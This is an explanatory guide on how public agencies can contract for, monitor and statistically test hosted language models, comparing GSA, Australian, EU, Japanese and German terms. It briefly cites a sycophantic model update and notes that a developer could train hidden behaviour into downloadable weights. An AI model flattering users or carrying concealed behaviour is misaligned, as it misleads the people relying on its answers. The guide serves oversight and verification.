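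The contractor has seven days after identifying a change to notify the agency, so the agency gets no advance warning. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days of noticing the problem. Under this clause, it could have notified an agency after the withdrawal and still met the deadline. The notice would still have been useful, because the agency could have reviewed the letters and decisions from the days when its staff were using the update.

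No notice would have been due during the weeks when Anthropic's 2025 infrastructure bugs went undetected, because nobody had identified them. A vendor that monitors its service poorly gets a later deadline than one that monitors it well. It is also unclear whose knowledge counts. If the developer knows of the fault but the integrator doesn't, the integrator can say it has identified nothing.

The contractor also makes the first judgement of what is material. The March draft's test was whether a change had materially increased bias or weakened guardrails. The October wording also requires the change itself to be material, which gives a contractor a second reason not to report it. OpenAI misjudged its GPT-4o update and would presumably have given no notice beforehand under either wording. An agency can limit the contractor's discretion by listing in its order the events that both sides will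 treat as material. The list might include any change to the model name, system prompt, filter settings or fallback model, and any drop of more than an agreed amount in the score on an agreed set of questions.

The vendor must give notice only of changes for the worse. Tightening a filter strengthens a guardrail, so the vendor may decide it has nothing to report even if the filter now blocks caseworkers' questions about domestic violence. The agency would then have to argue that the service performs worse. An order can avoid that argument by requiring notice of changes in either direction.

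Agencies would have trouble detecting breaches. According to Wiley, the contractor must report a material violation of the clause to the contracting officer within 72 hours, but a contractor that has decided a change isn't material will not think it has violated anything. Without a report from the contractor, the agency depends on its own monitoring, press reports or an insider.

The March draft was stronger on planned changes. It required the contractor to give 30 days' written notice before a planned material change to its disclosure of which AI systems it used, and 30 days' notice before adding a company to the supply chain or materially changing an existing one. An agency would have learned in advance if its integrator planned to move to another developer or cloud host. An agency that wants this notice can check its own contract for the same duties and ask for them if they are missing.

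A short list of events that trigger a retest is probably more useful than a duty to report every change. GovWin IQ warned that small firms reselling a frequently updated platform could struggle to keep up with the notices. Agencies also have to read them, and staff who received one for each new configuration label that Ristea and Mavroudis recorded would soon stop opening them.

### The right to test the production system

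Under the October clause, the government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses. This term depends least on the vendor's candour. The agency can run the assessments without waiting for a notice or showing that anything has gone wrong.

Zava points out that the right covers the system as deployed and configured for the government's users. That matters for faults like the ones in Claude Code, which did not affect the API. If an agency can test the application that caseworkers use, its questions pass through the same system prompt, retrieval and filters as the caseworkers' questions.

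How easily it can do so is less certain. The March draft required the contractor to provide tools and interfaces for automated tests, while the October clause calls for best efforts. If an application has only a chat window, a contractor might make its best efforts and testers would still have to paste in questions by hand. Zava sensibly advises trying the production route during the pilot, when the agency still has a choice of vendors. The agency should also settle who pays for the test traffic and whether the vendor's usage limits apply to it. With a limit of 500 requests a day, a test that needs 20,000 would take 40 days.

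The March draft treated the government's benchmarks and methods as government data and left the government free to keep them secret. It also barred contractors from using government data to train or improve their models. Under these terms, a vendor that tuned its service to the agency's test questions would have broken the contract as well as invalidated the test. The breach would be difficult to prove, but the ban would give an honest vendor's staff a clear rule for handling the test questions in their logs.

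The October clause still names "unsolicited ideological content" among the things the government may test for. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that she didn't know exactly what the phrase meant and that it could serve as a pretext for rejecting a vendor. The vagueness is also a technical problem, because if the two parties can't say in advance which answers would fail, a failed test is no evidence that the model has changed. The agency would do better to write down its criteria and score the accepted version against them before it scores anything else.

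### Records of routing and intermediate steps

An outside tester would need thousands of requests to detect some changes that leave traces inside the service. The October clause therefore requires a summary of the intermediate actions the system has recorded, its routing between models, the sources it retrieved and any access by human reviewers. The agency must be able to fetch this information, including an audit trail for administrators, through a documented API.

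For the caseworker's question about bank statements, such a record could show which passages of the policy manual the application attached and which model answered. If the contract named Claude Fable 5 but a classifier sent the request to an older Opus model, the record might show that. An agency could track the share of requests diverted each week, and a jump from 1% to 5% would be a good reason to investigate.

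The duty covers only functions that the system performs and records, so a service that doesn't log its routing has no routing records to provide. The much stricter March draft required a rationale for every routing decision. Many integrators are small customers of very large companies and would struggle to get such details from them. If a required capability is missing when GSA awards the contract, the October clause accepts best-effort development and an interim substitute.

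An agency may not own the technical logs. In March, GSA counted logs and metadata among the government's data and excluded only items such as token counts and processing times. Suppliers asked GSA at the July listening session to exclude all system-generated data, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The final definition excludes "technical system-level generated information". An agency that wants the returned model name, request identifier, region and software version with each answer should therefore list them in its order.

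These records are still the vendor's account of its own service. According to the clause, a summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", so a list of steps doesn't prove that the model reached its answer that way. An agency can check some entries against other evidence, such as its own tests. If the log lists one model for every request in a week, but that week's tests show two distinct patterns of answers, the agency should ask the contractor why. Zava suggests pulling one summary during the pilot to see what is missing.

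### Reaching the companies behind the contractor

An agency's contract binds the company that signed it, but the companies that can change the model are often further up the supply chain. The usual remedy is a *flow-down* clause, which requires the prime contractor to include the same duty in its subcontracts.

GSA tried three versions of the rule. The March version made the contractor responsible for every company that provided, operated or licensed the AI, even if that company was not a subcontractor. The June version set separate duties for developers, operators, integrators and service providers. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, warned that these duties would reach companies that were not party to the prime contract. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), a trade association of government contractors,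 called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Such a developer may not know that a given integrator exists, let alone have a contract with it. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the government, asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia, which makes the processors that most models run on, argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

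GSA largely sided with Nvidia. The October clause does not include the four roles, and it flows down only to subcontractors that handle government data. That limit is reasonable for protecting personal files, because a company that never receives the files can't leak them.

The clause defines a subcontractor as a company that processes, transmits or handles government data. This definition is poorly suited to verification because it can exclude the company that knows how the model has changed. Suppose a cloud host runs a developer's model on its own machines, and the agency's requests never leave them. The developer retrains the model and revises its filters, but it may handle no government data and so owe the agency nothing. The host handles every request but may know only that a new version has arrived. Wiley lists AI design and development among the tasks that trigger flow-down, so an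 agency could argue that the developer is covered, but the developer would cite the clause's definition in response.

The prime contractor's duty is also limited. It remains responsible for implementing the clause, but it need only make best efforts to vet its subcontractors, and it can demonstrate compliance by producing its flow-down terms, signed statements from subcontractors and records of the checks it made. An integrator could have all these documents and still not know about a recent update. Before signing, the agency should ask for the name of each company that can alter the serving configuration and whether that company has accepted the duty to give notice, so that it knows about any gaps, even those nobody can close.

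Where the clause binds a company, it overrides conflicting commercial terms, including those a user accepts by clicking. A provider must therefore meet the seven-day duty even if its own terms let it change the service without notice. Suppliers also objected to the override at the July session, but GSA kept it. The suppliers argued that GSA should follow commercial practice and that the clause might conflict with the law directing agencies to buy commercial products on ordinary terms.

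The revised version made larger concessions on other terms. It removed most references to "unbiased AI principles", which come from a 2025 executive order, and now requires reasonable efforts to make the model accurate, objective and open about uncertainty. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, thought the shorter version was much less open to political misuse, though an official could still pressure a vendor. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies, saw many improvements but also several terms that might still keep firms out of the federal market. That would hurt agencies too, because an agency with only one willing vendor has little bargaining power.

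### Suspension and the cost of leaving

The June draft let the government suspend a model until the contractor had dealt with performance issues, which implied that it could suspend only if there were such issues. The October text reads: "The Government retains the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time". An agency can therefore suspend the service as soon as its monitoring raises an alarm and look for the cause afterward. It doesn't need to prove a breach, which would often be impossible because it can see so little from outside.

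The main obstacle to stopping use of a model may be staff's reliance on it rather than fees. GSA's October 2026 agreement with Anthropic gives agencies a 40% discount on usage charged by the token, with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). On those terms, an agency that stops sending requests to the model incurs no further charges. But caseworkers who rely on the application still have letters to write, and an agency without a tested fallback will hesitate to use its right to stop. A flat annual licence adds a financial reason to hesitate, unless the contract provides for a refund.

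If the agency terminates the contract for cause, the contractor may owe *decommissioning costs*, the expense of removing the system. The March draft set no limit on these costs. In June GSA added a cap and, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains, required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination. The October clause sets the cap at 25% of the value of the affected task or delivery order. On a $2 million order, the contractor would owe at most $500,000, even if the agency spent more than that moving its documents, rewriting its prompts and retraining its staff.

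In the March draft, this liability arose only if the contractor had not complied with the unbiased AI principles. A contractor that told the agency about a degraded model two months late would have owed nothing under that paragraph. An agency should check what triggers the payment in its own version. It may also want a smaller remedy for late notice, such as a credit against the monthly bill, because vendors know that few agencies will terminate a working service over one missed deadline.

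### Federal policy, FedRAMP and local templates

The clause supplements rules that already bind federal agencies. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the general policy for buying AI in memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025. It directs agencies to guard against dependence on one vendor, provide for continued testing and monitoring, and stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. It also encourages terms requiring vendors to give notice before adding new AI features to a service. Because the memorandum is addressed to agencies, a vendor has no obligations under it until a contracting officer writes the policy into a contract. GSA's clause puts the policy into contract terms, with time periods specified in days.

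A second memorandum, M-26-04 (December 2025), carries out the executive order on unbiased AI. Agencies that buy language models must obtain basic documents, such as an acceptable-use policy and a model or system card, and a way for users to report bad answers. GSA's October clause still lets the government request documents and test methods tied to the unbiased AI principles. The reporting channel may be more useful than the system card for detecting changes, because users' complaints helped expose both the GPT-4o and the Claude problems.

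FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, has separate rules on when providers must give notice of changes. Under the process it introduced in 2025, a provider must give notice at least 30 business days before starting a "transformative" change, such as a new AI capability that uses federal data in a new way. For an "adaptive" change, the provider may give notice up to ten business days after finishing. FedRAMP's examples of adaptive changes include adding models to an already approved AI service, as long as no new service receives federal data.

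That division makes sense for security but has little to do with the quality of answers. Switching to a new model that gets the rules on self-employed tenants wrong could count as an adaptive change, or not be reportable at all, so long as the data stays on the same approved servers. An agency that receives a FedRAMP notice learns that something in the authorised system has changed and may decide to retest, but it cannot take the absence of a notice as evidence that the model behaves as it did before.

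State and local agencies usually have less bargaining power and fewer lawyers than federal agencies. The GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that the city of San José launched in 2023, publishes templates for them, including a vendor agreement and an AI FactSheet on which the vendor describes the system, its training data and its performance. If a county attaches the completed sheet to the contract, the vendor's description becomes a promise the county can enforce. The sheet describes the system only as it was when the sheet was completed, so the county also needs a contract that requires the vendor to update it by a set deadline and allows the county to run its own tests.

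A county might get GSA's terms more directly by buying through GSA's schedules, which federal law opens to state and local governments for information technology. The March draft defined "Government" to include every body authorised to buy through GSA. If the terms in the schedule contract keep that definition, a county that orders through the schedule could have the same testing and notice rights as a federal department. It should confirm this with GSA first, and it will still need someone to run the tests.

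## Contract terms and procurement cases in other countries

Other governments have published terms for buying AI, but most are templates that an agency may use, change or ignore. GSA's clause is unusual because American contracting officers must now put it into new contracts.

The most detailed template is Australia's *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)*, a complete contract from the Digital Transformation Agency for AI that a seller delivers as a cloud service. The agency offers it as guidance only. It builds on shorter model clauses from earlier in 2025, as techpartner.news' *DTA exploring AI use in tender evaluations* reported. Public buyers in the EU can use the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a working document that does not reflect the Commission's official position.

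Japanese ministries must follow the Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026), a guideline on buying and using generative AI. It doesn't bind vendors, so officials must secure vendors' cooperation through the tender, the contract and supervision. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has criteria for federal bodies that use generative models from outside suppliers. The criteria are a non-binding guide, according to the security consultancy usd.

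In the table, "by contract" means that the vendor has no duty until an official writes one into the contract.

| Terms | Status | Notice of changes | Testing | Inspection of records | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: GSA clause | Binding once in a contract | Within 7 days of identifying a harmful change; 30 or 15 days with a successor | Buyer may test | Summaries of recorded steps and routing | Suspension at any time; capped removal costs |
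| Australia: contract template | Optional | 90 days before a modification | Buyer may test | Logs, records and premises | Repair plan, then termination |
| EU: high-risk clauses | Optional | Updated documents after a "Substantial Modification" | Supplier must test in the buyer's environment on request | Logs; audit once a year or after a "Substantial Modification" | Time to fix, then default |
| Japan: guideline | Binding on ministries | By contract | By contract | By contract | By contract |
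| Germany: BSI criteria | Non-binding | By contract | By contract | By contract | By contract |

### Notice before a model changes

The Australian template requires 90 days' notice before a "Continuous Modification", which covers product changes, model tuning, retraining and error correction. The seller must describe the change, its date and any effect on performance, and the changed service must then pass the same acceptance tests as the original.

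On paper, this is much stronger than GSA's seven-day duty. The agency learns of the change before it happens, the vendor doesn't decide whether it is material, and tightening a filter counts as a change just as loosening it does.

Many sellers couldn't comply, though, because developers and cloud hosts often give them less than 90 days' notice. The seller might argue that the duty covers only its own modifications, not the developer's. The buyer could reply that the template holds the seller fully responsible regardless of which companies it relies on. The two sides would do better to settle this before signing, for example by requiring the seller to give 90 days' notice of its own changes and to pass on a developer's notice within two working days.

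The clause also has no exception for urgent repairs. A seller who followed it literally would have to give 90 days' notice before withdrawing a faulty update, such as OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. An agency should allow immediate fixes with same-day notice. It should also specify which changes are too small to report, because no agency could repeat its acceptance tests for every new configuration label.

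The template's second control may be more practical. The seller may use only an underlying model that the buyer has named or approved, and needs written approval for any change that would take the model outside the buyer's requirements. The template gives the model's country of origin, its ownership and the location of the data as examples of these requirements. If an agency adds the pinned version name to its requirements, the seller will need approval before moving to a successor.

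Anyone copying this clause should check its cross-references. The template contains one set of AI clauses for off-the-shelf products and another for products that come with integration services, with instructions to delete the set that doesn't apply. In the off-the-shelf set, the paragraphs on approving a model change and terminating after a refusal refer to clause numbers in the other set, so a buyer who keeps only the off-the-shelf set will have a contract that refers to deleted clauses.

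The EU clauses do not require the supplier to give notice before a change. The supplier must update its documentation at least with every "Substantial Modification" and then give the agency the updated version. A change qualifies only if the supplier's initial conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the clauses or alters the system's intended purpose. A supplier could therefore avoid this duty by listing "replacement of the language model by its successor" among its planned changes, so the agency should read that list before signing.

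It should also fill in the annex on accuracy, which the template leaves blank. If the annex required 92% correct answers on an agreed set of eligibility questions, an unplanned update that lowered the score to 85% would clearly affect compliance. With the annex blank, the two sides would have to argue about whether the system's accuracy was still "appropriate".

The version of Japan's guideline that ministries approved on 12 June 2026 adds points for the officials who run a service to consider when its model has a major update or large-scale additional training. They can consider an update only if they know about it, so the contract still has to require the vendor to tell them.

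The guideline also gives ministries a way to learn from each other. Each ministry's chief AI officer reports on its generative AI systems to an advisory board roughly every quarter. The board collects reports of serious incidents and advises on how to prevent them from happening again, and the Digital Agency circulates warnings to the chief AI officers. If one ministry finds that an update has damaged its service, others using the same model could hear about the problem before their own tests detect it.

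### Testing the live service

Australia's template lets the buyer test, monitor and validate the AI system without giving a reason, and it sets no limit on how often. It does not provide for a test account or a usage allowance, so the agency should add both.

In one optional warranty, the seller promises that the service will work no less favourably than any trial version it gave the buyer. An agency that keeps its questions and answers from the pilot then has a contractual baseline. In another optional warranty, the seller promises that updates and retraining will not have "any adverse effect" on functionality or performance. Sellers have good reason to resist that wording, because even a new model that is better at nearly everything will do worse on some questions. A limit on how far performance may drop for each type of task would be easier to agree and enforce.

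The template can also require the seller to test for drift. If the seller configures and monitors the system, it must ensure through its own testing that the system remains fit for its intended use, and the buyer can add wording that explicitly covers invented answers and model drift. This would suit an agency with no testers of its own, but the agency would depend on the seller to report its own failures.

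The EU clauses put most testing before delivery. The supplier must test against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that the parties set in advance, and must do so in the buyer's own environment on request. Such thresholds suit language models, whose answers vary from run to run. After delivery, the supplier has to keep the system compliant, but the clauses do not expressly let the buyer run its own tests whenever it likes. A buyer who wants to send 200 questions every week should write that into the contract rather than rely on its audit right.

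### Logs and audits

Both templates require the system to keep logs automatically. Under the Australian template, the logs must be able to record the system's decisions and outputs, and the seller must provide access to them throughout the contract. Under the EU template, the supplier keeps logs only "to the extent such logs are under its control" and hands them over when the contract ends. Real-time access is optional. For an application built on a hosted model, the integrator probably controls the log of questions and answers, while the cloud host controls the log of which machine and model handled them. The agency should therefore ask explicitly for the host's log.

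Australia's audit clause lets the buyer inspect premises and copy relevant records after reasonable notice, with each side paying its own costs. Another clause lets the buyer review the supply chain at any time. The seller must identify the companies in it and state what each one provides, and the buyer may require the seller to stop using one of them. GSA's flow-down rule can leave out a developer that handles no government data, whereas the Australian buyer can at least find out who the developer is and what it supplies. However, the seller can't give an auditor access to the offices of a developer such as Anthropic or Google.

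The EU clauses allow an audit once per calendar year or in relation to any "Substantial Modification". The agency can send an independent auditor and publish the conclusions, which could help other buyers of the same product. The agency pays the auditor, and it also pays a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs unless the audit finds that the supplier failed in its duties. An audit in February can't detect an unannounced update in June, and the right to an extra audit depends on a change that the supplier normally knows about first.

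Some of the EU terms fit hosted models poorly. The article on data assumes that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data used in development. An optional article on explaining decisions extends to source code and training data. An integrator that rents access to a closed model has neither the data nor the source code, so it cannot honestly promise them. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells called the 2025 revision "really minor" and found little in the accompanying commentary on how to put the clauses into practice or combine them with the rest of a contract.

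Japanese ministries buying cloud services for confidential information must normally choose from those registered under ISMAP, the government's security assessment programme. A cloud company can register the platform on which it offers generative models without including each model in the registration, so it could later add or replace a model without anyone assessing it. The Digital Agency warns ministries that choosing a registered service does not relieve them of the guideline's checks.

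### Remedies

If a change leaves an Australian agency with a materially worse service, the agency can demand a "Cure Plan". The seller has five days to submit one that gives the root cause, the repair, any temporary workaround and a timetable. The seller must keep working on the problem until the agency confirms in writing that it has been repaired.

If the repair fails, the agency may terminate under the template's clause on termination for convenience, although there is a separate clause on termination for fault. In many contracts, a buyer who terminates for convenience has to pay some of the seller's costs, so the agency should check which clause it wants to apply. Under the simpler EU route, the agency sets a reasonable period for fixing the defects an audit has found, and a supplier that misses the deadline is "in default by operation of law". What the agency can then claim depends on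 the rest of the contract and on national law.

Two other Australian terms cover what happens after a problem is detected. The system must have a "circuit-breaker" that lets the buyer stop it immediately. In the terms for integrated systems, an optional clause requires the seller to keep an agreed number of earlier versions of the system and restore one on request. An integrator can do this for its own prompts and retrieval software, but it can restore an old model only while the developer still serves it.

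The template's suggested service levels would not help an agency whose model has degraded. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends at least 99.5% availability a month and a three-hour limit for resolving serious outages, but a service can meet both while giving wrong answers. An agency could add to the service levels a minimum score on its own test questions. A failed test would then reduce the next bill without the agency having to threaten termination.

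### The postponed high-risk duties in the EU

The EU clauses follow the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the EU postponed by amending the Act in July 2026. The rules now apply from December 2027, instead of August 2026, to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as deciding who receives public benefits. They apply from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

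Until then, an agency buying a benefits system can't rely on the Act to obtain logs, instructions for use or accuracy figures from the provider, but it can demand all of them by contract. The model clauses require the supplier to meet their terms from delivery until the agreement ends, regardless of when the Act's own duties begin. Before December 2027, no regulator can penalise the provider for failing to meet the high-risk duties, so the agency has to enforce its contract itself.

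The delay also weakens the agency's negotiating position. Early in 2026, a buyer could tell vendors that they would have to do this work by August anyway. A vendor can now reply that it has another year to comply and will charge extra to do so early. Under the model clauses, the supplier charges no additional fee for this work unless the parties agree otherwise, so vendors will probably try to change that term or raise the price elsewhere.

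A four-year contract starting in January 2027 would run for eleven months before the statutory duties begin and for about three years afterwards. The agency should make the contractual duties apply from the first day and state that the statutory duties will add to them. Otherwise it may have to renegotiate mid-contract with a vendor it already depends on.

The postponement doesn't affect the documents that model developers must already give integrators under Article 53. It also matters little for systems outside the high-risk category, such as a tool that only tidies the wording of letters. The EU has a lighter set of clauses for those systems, which encourages suppliers to provide technical documentation, user instructions and logging, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems*.

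### What is public about actual purchases

Templates show what an agency could ask for. Published information about real purchases gives much less idea of what agencies obtained.

The UK's Insolvency Service, which handles bankruptcies and company failures, signed a contract, *Generative AI Productionising*, that began on 15 August 2025. The supplier was to turn four prototypes into working services, look for further uses and deploy an external chatbot. The prototypes use retrieval, so their answers depend on the documents supplied as well as on the model. The contract's description of the work does not name the model or its host, and it includes no test the services must pass.

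In Japan, about fifteen public bodies in Saitama Prefecture, including the cities of Kumagaya and Tokorozawa, planned to share one generative AI service from April 2026. The stated aims are lower costs and more efficient work. Washinmura's *Saitama Prefecture* (2026) identifies the product as Shift Plus's Jichitai AI zevo, which works with LGWAN, the closed network that connects Japanese local governments. A closed network protects data on its way to the service, but agencies can't use it to verify which model answers or who can change that model.

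Australia's Digital Transformation Agency uses Copilot, an office assistant that Microsoft hosts. Staff use it to summarise documents, draft emails and analyse data, according to a transparency notice updated in November 2024. The agency wrote its AI contract template later, so Microsoft may not owe it the template's 90 days' notice of changes to Copilot.

None of these three descriptions includes a model version, a test result, or an account of what happened when a model changed. The agencies may well have tested their services and kept the results private. But a council considering the same product can't learn from their experience, and a citizen who received a wrong answer can't find out whether the agency had checked the version that produced it.

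Agencies could publish more with little extra work. A one-page record could name the model and its host, give the date and score of the acceptance test, and list every later change with its retest result. The test questions should stay private. The optional terms in the Australian template let the buyer publish the seller's reports, and the EU clauses allow audit conclusions to be published.

### Bargaining power

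A vendor has little reason to rewrite its standard terms for a town that will spend a few thousand euros a year. Even national templates meet resistance. The law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2025) objected that Australia's model clauses do not recognise the buyer's role in using AI safely. The buyer often controls the data that goes into the system, so the seller may be unable to check its quality or keep the required records. The objection is fair, since a vendor shouldn't be held responsible for errors that follow from a benefits office uploading an outdated policy manual. The cloud template partly addresses this by releasing the seller from some duties, including those on fairness, to the extent that the buyer caused the breach.

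Buyers are also unsure which terms apply. *DMP2's Software and Cloud module updated to combat ambiguity, unclear guidance* (Pollock, 2026) reported that Australian agencies and sellers asked for clearer guidance on the AI provisions and on when to use a vendor's own licence agreement. The template makes terms that staff accept by clicking "I agree" unenforceable, but this protects an agency only if the vendor has signed it.

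A rule that binds the buyer can strengthen its negotiating position. Japanese ministries may not, in principle, enter confidential information into a cloud service that is open to the general public and requires only acceptance of standard terms. A ministry's request for a negotiated contract is therefore credible, because the vendor can't win work involving confidential information without one. A city council could adopt a similar rule for case files.

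Small buyers can also join together, as the bodies in Saitama did. Britain has a central purchasing system for AI, which the government extended in November 2025. In Germany, the IT-Planungsrat's *KI-Infrastruktur* (2024) recommended a shared platform on which federal, state and local authorities could develop, buy and use generative AI. A joint contract is larger, and its members can share the work of testing. If writing the questions and reading the doubtful answers takes 30 working days a year, fifteen members need to contribute only two days each. They would also have more users reporting to one place, which helps them find faults that affect a small share of requests. However, a bad update would reach all of them on the same day.

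A buyer negotiating alone should ask for things the vendor can easily provide, such as a pinned version, a setting that prevents automatic upgrades and a forwarded copy of every retirement notice. The right to leave without a fee within, say, 60 days of any model change is probably more useful than a promise of advance notice, because the vendor can honour that right even when the developer gives no warning.

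### Hosting an open-weight model

An agency can avoid much of this negotiation by downloading a model with public weights and running it on its own machines. Many German federal projects do so. *Digitale Souveränität und grosse Sprachmodelle in der Bundesverwaltung*, a study available from the federal digital ministry (BMDS), assessed how far these projects could switch models, shape their own systems and influence providers. Most of the models run on the administration's own hardware, and most are open models from outside Europe. According to ÖFIT, a German research centre for public-sector IT, the projects can replace a model with low to moderate effort or have several adequate alternatives. They also don't need an outside provider for any essential part of running or developing the applications.

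An agency that runs the model itself can verify much more. It can check the weights by their hash, as it would with any installed program. It chooses when to update and can keep the old model beside the new one for as long as it likes. The developer can't retire the agency's copy or add a filter without the agency's knowledge. If answers get worse, the agency's engineers can inspect every layer of the serving configuration.

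An agency that hosts its own model still needs to test it. A matching hash shows that the weights are the same, but not that the model performs well or that the developer trained no hidden behaviour into it. The agency's own technicians can also cause a silent update by installing new serving software or shortening the system prompt without telling the benefits office, which leaves caseworkers no better off than with a careless vendor. The agency therefore still needs a change log and a rule about who approves changes. "Low to moderate effort" also describes how hard it is to replace a model, and the replacement may still answer eligibility questions differently.

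An agency that uses a downloaded model also gives up some protection, because it usually has no contract with the developer. Nobody owes it a warning about a newly discovered flaw, a repair or compensation. The agency also can't use models whose developers keep the weights private, which may include the best ones for its work.

Cost depends heavily on volume. Suppose 2,000 caseworkers each send 20 requests a day, and each request uses 3,000 tokens, including the retrieved passages and the answer. Over 220 working days, they would use 26.4 billion tokens. At an assumed average price of $2 per million tokens, a hosted model would cost $52,800 a year. One engineer to look after the agency's own servers would probably cost more than that, even before the agency bought any hardware, and the machines would be mostly idle at night and at weekends. At this scale, self-hosting is hard to justify as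 a way to save money, but the control it provides may be worth paying for if the model influences decisions on people's income.

Agencies can lower costs by sharing servers. ÖFIT's *Vorstudie* (2025) examined how German authorities could reuse and standardise each other's generative AI systems. But a benefits office that uses a model on another authority's servers still has only black-box access and does not control updates. A public host may be more willing to open its logs and has no commercial secrets to protect, but the benefits office should still get its notice period and its right to test in writing.

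An agency could also run most of its work on a hosted service and keep a smaller open model in reserve for essential tasks, such as finding the right passage in the policy manual. The reserve model would need its own acceptance test and an occasional trial run. The agency could then suspend the main service after an alarm, and caseworkers could still do their jobs.

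## Testing the model before accepting it

An agency uses an acceptance test to decide whether to take a service. The test also provides a *baseline*, the recorded results of the accepted version, for comparison with later results. An agency in a hurry to launch may keep only the final score. This becomes a problem when it has 30 days to test a successor, because the method of comparing two versions that takes the fewest resources requires the result of every case.

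### Building the test

The test cases should come from the agency's own work. Public benchmarks, the standard question sets that developers use to compare models, help an agency draw up a shortlist, but they don't cover its policy manual. A benefits office could take a random sample of 500 questions that caseworkers asked the help desk last year, keeping the spelling mistakes and missing details. It should replace real names and account numbers with invented ones, since a trial account may lack the privacy terms of the production contract.

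A random sample contains few examples of anything rare. If 1% of questions concern domestic violence, a sample of 500 will include about five, so the office needs an extra set of cases on that subject, scored separately. Even if the model gets all n cases in the extra set right, its true error rate on that subject could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That limit is 5% for 60 cases and 1% for 300.

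The office should write its scoring rule before anyone sees the model's answers. For example, the office might accept an answer that reaches the right outcome and cites a supporting passage, and reject any answer that invents a requirement. It also has to decide which mistakes matter most. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the EU, gives the example of a hiring tool, where one buyer may worry most about missing strong candidates and another about letting weak ones through. A benefits office similarly has to decide whether it is worse to discourage eligible tenants or to encourage ineligible ones.

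The integrator will also want cases for adjusting the system prompt and retrieval. If it uses the test cases for this, the score will measure only how well it fitted the application to those questions. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests two to five cases for a first look, 70–80% of the total for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final score, though it adds that absolute numbers matter more than percentages. An agency that needs 500 cases for the final score could give the integrator 200 others for tuning.

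The test should use the same access route as staff, with the same type of account, region, system prompt and filters. A benefits office, for example, should send questions through the caseworkers' application. Some should be follow-up questions in a session that has sat idle, since Claude Code's forgetting bug appeared in such sessions. The office should also use a fixed copy of the policy manual for the test. If the manual changes, the right answers may change too, and a later comparison would confuse those changes with changes in the model.

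A small trial run will expose broken software before the agency spends money on the full test. The International Network advises testers to check that early results roughly match the developer's published scores and to investigate large gaps, because the host may be running a compressed or misconfigured copy of the model.

For every request, the agency should store the full input and output, the retrieved passages, the time, the region, the model name returned, all the settings and the version of the test software. It should store each score with the name of whoever gave it.

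### Why each case needs several runs

A model can give different answers to the same question, so its score on a single run depends partly on chance. Repeating each case, say five times, shows how much the score varies between runs.

It also helps to be clear about what the score describes. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarises a February 2026 NIST publication that distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is how well a model does on the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is how well it would do on the much larger population of similar questions.

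Suppose the model always answers 440 of the 500 cases acceptably, always fails 20, and answers the other 40 acceptably half the time. Its average score is 92%. The table gives the 95% margins around that figure.

| What the score describes | One run per case | Five runs per case |
|---|---|---|
| These 500 cases | ±1.2 points | ±0.6 points |
| All similar questions | ±2.4 points | ±2.1 points |

Running the model more times on the same test cases barely reduces uncertainty about how it will perform on the wider population of cases, because most of that uncertainty comes from which cases were sampled. An agency deciding whether to accept a model needs to know how it will handle the questions staff ask next year, so it should focus on adding test cases. Extra runs help much more with a later comparison on the same cases.

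The way an agency combines the runs also affects the score. Some benchmarks count a question as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Under that rule, a question the model gets right half the time would pass 97% of the time with five attempts. A caseworker usually asks once, so the average over all runs is the fairer measure.

### How many cases a test needs

For a single run of n cases with a share p of acceptable answers, the 95% margin is

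1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 92% of 500 cases are acceptable, the margin of error is the 2.4 points shown in the table, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89.6% to 94.4%. Halving the margin would take four times as many cases.

The contract should say whether a pass mark applies to the model's test score or to its true success rate. If the mark is 90%, a model that scores 460 out of 500 (92%) has passed on the first reading but not the second, because it would need about 462 to show that its true rate is above 90%. A model whose true rate is 92% would score below 462 more often than not, so requiring that score would often reject a model that is good enough. Accepting any score of 450 or more would let through some models that aren't. The parties should agree on the rule before the test, since afterwards each will favour the one that suits it.

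Comparing two versions takes more cases. The agency first chooses a *false-alarm rate*, which is how often the test will report a change when nothing has changed, and then the *power*, which is how often it will report a change of a given size when there is one. Common choices are 5% and 80%. If the agency uses different cases for each version, the number it needs per version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

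where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of acceptable answers. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%. For a fall from 92% to 89%, n is about 1,500, or 3,000 cases in all.

A three-point fall can justify that much work because it raises the share of unacceptable answers from 8% to 11%. In an office whose 2,000 caseworkers each send 20 requests a day, that means 1,200 more unacceptable answers daily.

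### Running the same cases on both versions

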